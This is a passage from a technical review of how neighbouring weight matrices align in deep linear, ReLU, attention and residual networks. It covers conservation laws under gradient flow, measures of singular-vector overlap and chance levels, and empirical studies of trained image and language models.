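Timor and colleagues also proved that the layers of very deep ReLU networks tend toward rank one when the weights are as small as fitting the data allows. Suppose a network with k layers, each with a Frobenius norm of at most B, fits a set of non-negative targets. Adding single-neuron layers and spreading the norm evenly gives a network with k' layers that computes the same function with a norm of only B^(k/k') per layer. If some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, the layers' largest singular values must average at least 1, or the output would be too small to match that target. In the smallest-norm network with k' layers that fits the data, the average ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm is therefore at least B^(−k/k').

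The bound is weaker for classification because the outputs can have either sign. A ReLU blocks negative numbers, so the extra layers need two neurons to carry both signs. The table shows the two guarantees when a two-layer network with norms of 4 fits the data.

| Depth of the trained network | Guaranteed average ratio, regression | Guaranteed average ratio, classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
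| 10 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The values in the classification column cannot exceed 0.71, which is the ratio of a matrix with two equal singular values, so the theorem allows every layer to have rank two.

Both guarantees apply to the global optimum, and no theorem shows that gradient flow reaches it. For classification, the known result guarantees only a stationary point. For regression, Timor and colleagues appeal to weight decay, which favours small norms but does not necessarily find the smallest. The bounds also apply to each layer separately, so they do not limit how far u_k can be from v_(k+1).

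### ReLU networks as gated linear networks

A ReLU network is linear on any set of inputs that activate the same neurons. Jarvis and colleagues build on this with gated deep linear networks, linear networks with switches that turn neurons or connections on and off for each example. If the switches match which neurons are active in a ReLU network, the two networks produce the same output throughout training. This copy is no easier to analyse, so they look for a small number of switching patterns that reproduce the ReLU network. Each pattern defines a pathway that learns from its own examples as a linear network would.

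Their simplest test has four points. In the first two coordinates, the points are the corners of a square, with equal labels on opposite corners, so no line in that plane separates the classes. A third coordinate equals +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. A network with two pathways, one per class, can use the third coordinate, while a network with four pathways can fit each point separately.

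The 2013 theory predicts which of the two a ReLU network will resemble, because the time to learn a mode from small weights is roughly proportional to 1/s. In the two-pathway network, the square's coordinates cancel within each class, which leaves a strength of Δ/2. In the four-pathway network, each pathway sees one point of length √(2 + Δ²), a quarter of the data, so its strength is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two are equal at

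Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

With Δ = 1, the two-pathway network has a strength of 0.5 and the four-pathway network 0.43, so the two-pathway network learns faster. With Δ = 0.5, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.375, and the four-pathway network learns faster. In simulations with 128 hidden neurons, the loss curve of the ReLU network followed that of the faster gated network. A ReLU network therefore learns a nonlinear boundary for any Δ below about 0.82, although a linear one exists for every Δ above zero.

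In this view, the three-point example has three pathways, each with perfectly matched weights, and the mismatch appears only when the full matrices are compared. This fits Le and Jegelka's result that neurons active on the same examples still follow the linear law among themselves. Measuring u_k and v_(k+1) on whole matrices can therefore miss alignment within groups of neurons.

However, the gated theory assumes data alignment within each pathway, which Jarvis and colleagues support by citing silent alignment. They also assume that a single set of input directions diagonalises the correlation matrices of all the pathways. The theory requires them to know the gates, which they guess from the structure of the task for small problems and otherwise recover by clustering the activity of a ReLU network.

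### Where the linear law survives

The full law holds for any two neighbouring matrices with no activation between them, so parts of a nonlinear network can behave like a deep linear network. Le and Jegelka's Corollary 1 covers a ReLU classifier whose last K layers are linear, trained with the logistic loss on linearly separable data. If the initial loss is below ℓ(0) and the limit direction of the weights has no zero entries, the last K layers approach rank one and align with each other.

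The alignment bound in Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 proof does not depend on the data, so it also holds for linear layers on top of any network, even one whose features keep changing. The condition on zero entries is stricter than it looks, since the limit direction of the original three-point example has three zero entries.

Linear residual blocks, which add a transformed copy of the input to their output, weaken the bound. If the copy passes through a trainable matrix, each such block between a layer and the end of the network divides the guaranteed squared ratio by 8. The guaranteed ratio is 0.35 with one block and 0.13 with two. Le and Jegelka suggest that this explains why Ji and Telgarsky measured ratios below 1 in a trained image network.

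#### Query and key matrices

Attention layers, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on information from the others, contain linear pairs as a matter of course. The layer scores the relevance of one position to another with a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and the scores depend on them only through the product Q^T K. It then passes on information through a value matrix V and an output matrix O, which appear only as V^T O. Gradient flow therefore conserves

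Q Q^T − K K^T and V V^T − O O^T.

Marcotte and colleagues proved that a layer with a single attention head has no independent conserved quantities beyond its two conserved matrices, provided that sequences have more than two positions and the weights have full rank. With several heads, each head conserves its own two matrices, but whether anything else is conserved is an open question. For a head of dimension 64, each conserved matrix has 2,080 independent entries.

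Marcotte and colleagues also studied how layers interact in larger networks. A skip connection around a block doesn't change the block's conservation laws, because adding the input to the output doesn't alter any derivative with respect to the weights. But they proved that in residual ReLU networks, including convolutional ones with full-width filters, no conserved quantity links the last matrix of one block to the first matrix of the next. The skip connection carries signals past both matrices, so rescaling the pair changes the output. In the softmax layer, which turns final scores into probabilities, each column of the weight matrix keeps a constant sum, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

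As with two linear layers, if training enlarges some directions far beyond the starting imbalance, and by clearly different amounts, Q and K must come to share those directions. The law does not guarantee this growth. In the linear theorem, the growth comes from a classification loss on separable data, and no comparable theorem covers a language model's attention layers during training.

The choice of optimiser matters more. Plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps breaks the law only slowly, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed, in the direction that lowers the loss. In numerical tests, they found no conserved quantities for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except in the case of a single weight per layer described earlier.

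## 2018 to 2026: measurements in trained nonlinear networks

These theorems don't determine how well the layers of an ordinary trained network align, so researchers have to measure it. The early evidence was indirect because Saxe and colleagues tracked only the strength of each mode in their tanh network. Direct measurements since then have mostly found weak alignment between neighbouring weight matrices. Networks with skip connections show other regularities, some of which are also called alignment.

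### Measures and chance levels

The simplest measure is the overlap |v_(k+1) · u_k| of the top singular vectors. Each coordinate of a random unit vector in a hidden layer of width n is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, so two unrelated directions have an average overlap of about √(2/(πn)). For n = 1,024 this is 0.025, and about one random pair in twenty exceeds 0.06. An overlap of 0.3 in such a layer is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although the two vectors are 73 degrees apart.

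The top singular vectors are only one pair in the full overlap matrix, whose entries are |u_i · v_j| for singular vector i of the lower layer and j of the upper layer. If the layers share all their singular vectors in the same order of strength, this matrix is the identity. If the order differs, some of the 1s lie off the diagonal, so measuring only the diagonal misses them. Taking the largest entry in each row finds them but raises the chance level, because the largest of many random overlaps is much bigger than the average.

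Individual singular vectors also become unreliable when singular values are close. A tiny change in one layer's weights can rotate two such vectors by 45 degrees within their plane, which lowers the diagonal overlaps from 1 to 0.71 even though the layers fit each other as well as before. Subspace overlap avoids this problem by summing the squares of all m² overlaps between the two layers' top m singular vectors and dividing by m. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and m/n on average if they are unrelated.

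| Width n | Average overlap of two random vectors | Largest of n random overlaps | Random subspace overlap, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | about 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | about 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | about 0.06 | 0.002 |

According to *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026), the gap between a layer's two leading eigenvalues is usually very small in the BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo language models, and the leading eigenvectors of successive layers typically point in quite different directions.

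A high spectral-to-Frobenius ratio cannot replace any of these measures, because it describes only one layer. The layers [1 0; 0 0] and [0 1; 0 0] both have a ratio of 1, but the second maps every output of the first to zero. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the ratio and the overlap rise together, but the proof does not carry over to ReLU networks, so researchers have to measure the two separately there.

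### The AlexNet test

Ji and Telgarsky ended their 2018 paper with a preliminary experiment on a nonlinear network. They used stochastic gradient descent to train AlexNet, a convolutional image network with ReLUs and max-pooling, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They computed the spectral-to-Frobenius ratio of its last three layers, which are dense, meaning every input connects to every output.

For an n × m matrix, the ratio is smallest when all the singular values are equal, where it is 1/√min(n, m). Random weights start somewhat higher, at about 1/√n + 1/√m.

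| Inputs and outputs of the layer | Smallest possible ratio | Ratio of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 4,096 and 10 | 0.316 | 0.33 |

Ji and Telgarsky found that the ratios in the trained network were much larger than the smallest possible values. For the middle layer, the fairer baseline is twice the one they used.

The experiments used two sets of starting weights. One was PyTorch's default, which gives the first two dense layers a Frobenius norm of about 37 and the last one a norm of about 1.8. The other was Gaussian, scaled so that each layer had a norm of 4. The conservation law keeps the differences between squared norms constant, even with ReLUs, so layers that start with equal norms keep them equal. Smaller norms also leave less random noise in the weights. If training adds a single strong direction and leaves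 the random part unchanged, that direction needs a singular value of about 76 to bring the ratio to 0.9 from a norm of 37, but only about 8 from a norm of 4.

Ji and Telgarsky describe the result as a reduced form of the alignment phenomenon. But they measured only the ratio, not the angle between u_k and v_(k+1). The experiment is evidence that the dense layers moved toward rank one, but it doesn't show whether adjacent layers became aligned.

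### Neighbouring layers in four kinds of network

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured the overlaps themselves throughout training. The four main experiments cover common uses of neural networks:

- VGG-16, a convolutional network, classifying CIFAR-10 images
- a UNet generating images of handwritten digits
- an LSTM, a recurrent network, transcribing speech
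- a 12-layer transformer with 160 million weights, modelling text

Yunis trained each network with three random seeds and mostly standard settings. For each pair of neighbouring matrices, he tracked the first 100 diagonal entries of the overlap matrix and averaged the first ten as a summary. He found little signal off the diagonal.

Applying the measure outside dense layers requires choices, and the ones Yunis made favour finding alignment. A convolutional filter takes input from several positions. Yunis compared the output directions of one layer with the input directions at the centre of the next layer's filter, because the edges aligned less well. An LSTM layer stores four matrices together, and he used the one with the highest alignment.

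He found little alignment. The layers were not balanced at the start of training, and the overlaps changed during training. The top singular vectors aligned weakly shortly after training began, but this alignment then faded. This part of the thesis is based on a 2024 paper by Yunis, Patel and colleagues. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* used the same four tasks and measure, and reported that weak alignment developed and became more diffuse over time.

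The singular values behaved more like those of a deep linear network. Large ones grew faster than small ones, and the effective rank of nearly all the matrices fell. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last barely changed a network's performance. In a balanced linear network, low rank in each layer occurs together with alignment, but these networks developed low rank with almost no alignment. Yunis concludes that some other mechanism must lower the rank in these networks.

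The transformer showed one stable pattern, a set of bands across its depth where the query and key matrices meet. Yunis attributes the bands to the lack of an activation function between the two matrices, which also means the full conservation law still holds there. Differences in dimension could also explain part of the contrast. He compared queries and keys separately for each attention head, where the shared space has only 64 dimensions and the chance level is 0.10. The output matrix of an attention layer meets the next matrix in 768 dimensions, where the chance level is 0.03, so even random weights would produce faint bands.

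#### What strengthens or weakens the alignment

Weight decay removes the imbalance between linear layers. Yunis tested its effect on four nonlinear networks, raising the coefficient in steps up to 0.1 for VGG-16 and up to 10 for the other three. Stronger decay lowered the rank in all four, but only the transformer became tightly aligned, and only at the strongest decay. Its aligned pairs included matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Weight decay that strong is unusual. At the transformer's peak step size of 0.0006, it shrinks every weight by 0.6% per step, which would halve the imbalance of a linear network in about 60 steps.

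The labels also affect alignment. Yunis trained a four-layer ReLU-type network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both runs used no weight decay and reached zero training error. With true labels, the middle layers had low rank and stayed aligned. With random labels, the layers aligned early but later lost alignment, and their rank stayed much higher. VGG-16 and the LSTM showed the same difference more weakly, although the LSTM could not memorise all the random labels. The four-layer result is the clearest sign in the thesis that alignment depends on structure in the task, and that network is the one most similar to a deep linear network.

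Yunis trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PyTorch's default starting weights multiplied by factors between 0.001 and 1. Smaller starting weights led to somewhat stronger alignment, as the linear theory predicts. The effect of step size is unclear, because Yunis writes in the text that alignment was strongest at 0.01, the middle of three step sizes, but in the caption for the same experiment that alignment increased with step size.

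In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Yunis reproduced this in a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition, and the error on new examples fell as the weight matrices became low-rank. The embedding matrix, which turns symbols into vectors, began to align with the first attention matrix early in training. This alignment started among the middle singular vectors and gradually moved to the top ones. A 12-layer network that grokked on handwritten digits also became low-rank as it generalised, but its alignment did not move towards the top singular vectors in this way.

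Yunis also examined saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the two matrices of a feed-forward block, only the top singular vectors aligned, and this happened much later in training in the largest model. The average alignment over the first ten pairs of singular vectors was higher in the largest model. Greater width cannot explain this increase, because the alignment expected by chance is lower in wider layers.

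#### Activations between the layers

These measurements compare whole weight matrices and ignore the activation function between them. Yunis considers this a limitation and suggests measuring alignment after the activation, on particular inputs. The three-point ReLU example, whose layers match only within groups of neurons, illustrates how much the activation can matter.

One way to include the activations is to use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in a block's input changes its output. For two matrices with a ReLU between them, the Jacobian at a given input is W_2 D W_1, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Jacobian therefore varies with the input. Researchers have used Jacobians mainly to compare whole blocks in networks with skip connections.

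### Alignment between residual blocks

A residual network adds the output of each block to its input, h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i). Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, computed the Jacobian J_i of each block's F_i. They trained dense and convolutional networks on five image datasets and found that the top singular vectors of the J_i aligned across the whole depth of the network. The left and right singular vectors also aligned with each other. The starting weights showed none of this alignment.

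This is a stronger relation than layer alignment. In an aligned linear network, u_k matches v_(k+1), but u_k and v_k are usually unrelated, and so are the singular vectors of layers further apart. A linear network can use different directions in each hidden layer, but a skip connection prevents this because it carries the same coordinates through every block.

Li and Papyan also found that the top singular value of block i was close to 1/i. Together with alignment, this makes the hidden vectors move in a straight line at constant speed. If J_i = (1/i) u u^T, block i multiplies the component of the hidden vector along u by 1 + 1/i. The first three blocks multiply it by 2, 3/2 and 4/3, so the component grows to 2, 3 and 4 times its original size.

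This alignment did not occur when Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from an eight-block network, but that result has little bearing on layer alignment. Their measure tests whether the singular vectors of one block also diagonalise the Jacobian of another. A perfectly aligned deep linear network without skip connections would generally fail it too, because its hidden layers can use different directions.

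The finding is supported by a simplified model for binary classification, in which one optimises the Jacobians directly and penalises their squared norms. This model provably has a global optimum with aligned Jacobians of rank one, but the proof does not show that gradient descent reaches it. Real blocks also cannot take on every possible Jacobian. The experiments used much stronger weight decay than usual, up to 0.1, which strengthened the alignment.

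#### Blocks in language models

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, applied a similar test to more than 30 language models. For each prompt, they took the top K left and right singular vectors of one block's Jacobian and checked whether these vectors also diagonalised another block's Jacobian. They found this coupling in the trained models but not in untrained ones. In two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, it grew throughout training and became stronger between nearby blocks than between distant ones.

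Models with more coupling also did better on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. Part of that correlation may come from how Aubry and colleagues define the coupling score. They divide the mismatch between the two Jacobians by the sum of the top K singular values and subtract the result from 1. If two blocks have unrelated singular vectors and K equal singular values, the coupling score is about 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. In the comparison between models, K was a tenth of the embedding width, so wider models start from a higher baseline. Aubry and colleagues report that coupling predicted benchmark scores better than width did, which is some evidence that the baseline does not account for the whole correlation.

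Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) report the closest test of layer alignment in recent language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples, this time including the skip connection. They measured the subspace overlap between the top 64 output directions of each block and the top 64 input directions of the next, which is the block-level counterpart of comparing u_k with v_(k+1). In all three models, the overlap was at or near the chance level of 64/4,096, or about 0.016.

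Both results can hold at once. Suppose every block has the same Jacobian J = s u v^T, with u perpendicular to v and s large. The blocks then share all their singular vectors, so Aubry and colleagues' test gives perfect coupling. But the output direction u of each block is perpendicular to the input direction v of the next, so the forward overlap is close to zero. The blocks also do not amplify each other's output, because J² = 0 and L blocks in a row give I + L J. Fernando and Guitchounts' measurements within single blocks are consistent with this explanation. Without the skip connection, the overlap between a block's own input and output subspaces stayed below about 0.20 at every depth in Llama, whereas Li and Papyan found matching left and right singular vectors in image networks.

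The language models nevertheless compress their input strongly. In Llama, the effective rank of the product of all the Jacobians was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 with random weights to about 42 at the end of pretraining. Fernando and Guitchounts traced the effect to the part of each Jacobian that makes it non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Removing this part while keeping the eigenvalues raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. In the deep linear theory, a low-rank product comes from aligned layers whose strong directions reinforce each other, but these models reach one with almost no overlap between the strongest directions of neighbouring blocks.

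#### The two matrices within a block

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) studied the product M = W_out W_in of the last and first weight matrices in a residual block, ignoring the nonlinearity between them. In trained networks, M has an unusually large component along the identity matrix, usually negative. They measure this component by |tr M| / ‖M‖_F, where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries.

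Thakur and Khoury used this signal to pair the shuffled input and output matrices of feed-forward blocks, and matched every pair correctly in six families of language models. With random weights, at most 4% of the pairs were correct. A 24-layer image network with skip connections also reached 100%, while the same network without them stayed at 3%, although it trained to a similar loss. Thakur and Khoury propose, as a plausible but unproven mechanism, that the two matrices receive correlated updates because together they produce a single correction to the skip connection.

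An identity component is different from layer alignment, and in the extreme case it is almost the opposite. For example, the product of W_in = [2 0; 0 1] and W_out = [−0.5 0; 0 −1] is −1 times the identity. The matrices share their singular vectors, but W_out is weakest in the direction where W_in is strongest, so the overlap of u_1 and v_2 is zero. In real blocks the identity is only one component of M, and measuring it does not determine how the top singular vectors relate.

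### Weights, features and average gradients

Some studies compare singular vectors with what a network represents, which makes them closer to data alignment. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that the singular vectors of attention matrices lined up with features in a model whose features they could observe directly. They also derived conditions under which this alignment should be expected. In real language models, where the features are hidden, they tested whether attention scores break down into a few singular components, as alignment would predict, and found evidence that they do.

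In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin proposed that in a trained network W_k^T W_k is approximately proportional to the average of g g^T over the training examples. Here W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. The first matrix shows which input directions the layer's weights amplify most, and the second shows which of those directions most affect the network's output.

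In a balanced deep linear network, the relation follows from the conservation law. The average of g g^T is (W_L ... W_k)^T (W_L ... W_k). Balance allows one to replace W_L^T W_L in the middle of this product by W_(L−1) W_(L−1)^T, and to continue downward until only layer k remains. The result is

(W_k^T W_k)^(L−k+1).

The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors. With one output they have rank one, and the proportionality is exact.

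The relation does not require layer alignment, though. The clearest example is the three-point ReLU network, whose layers have exactly zero overlap. Its first layer has W_1^T W_1 = [2 0; 0 1]. The gradients g of its output at the three training points are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the average of g g^T is [2 0; 0 1] divided by 3, which is exactly proportional to W_1^T W_1.
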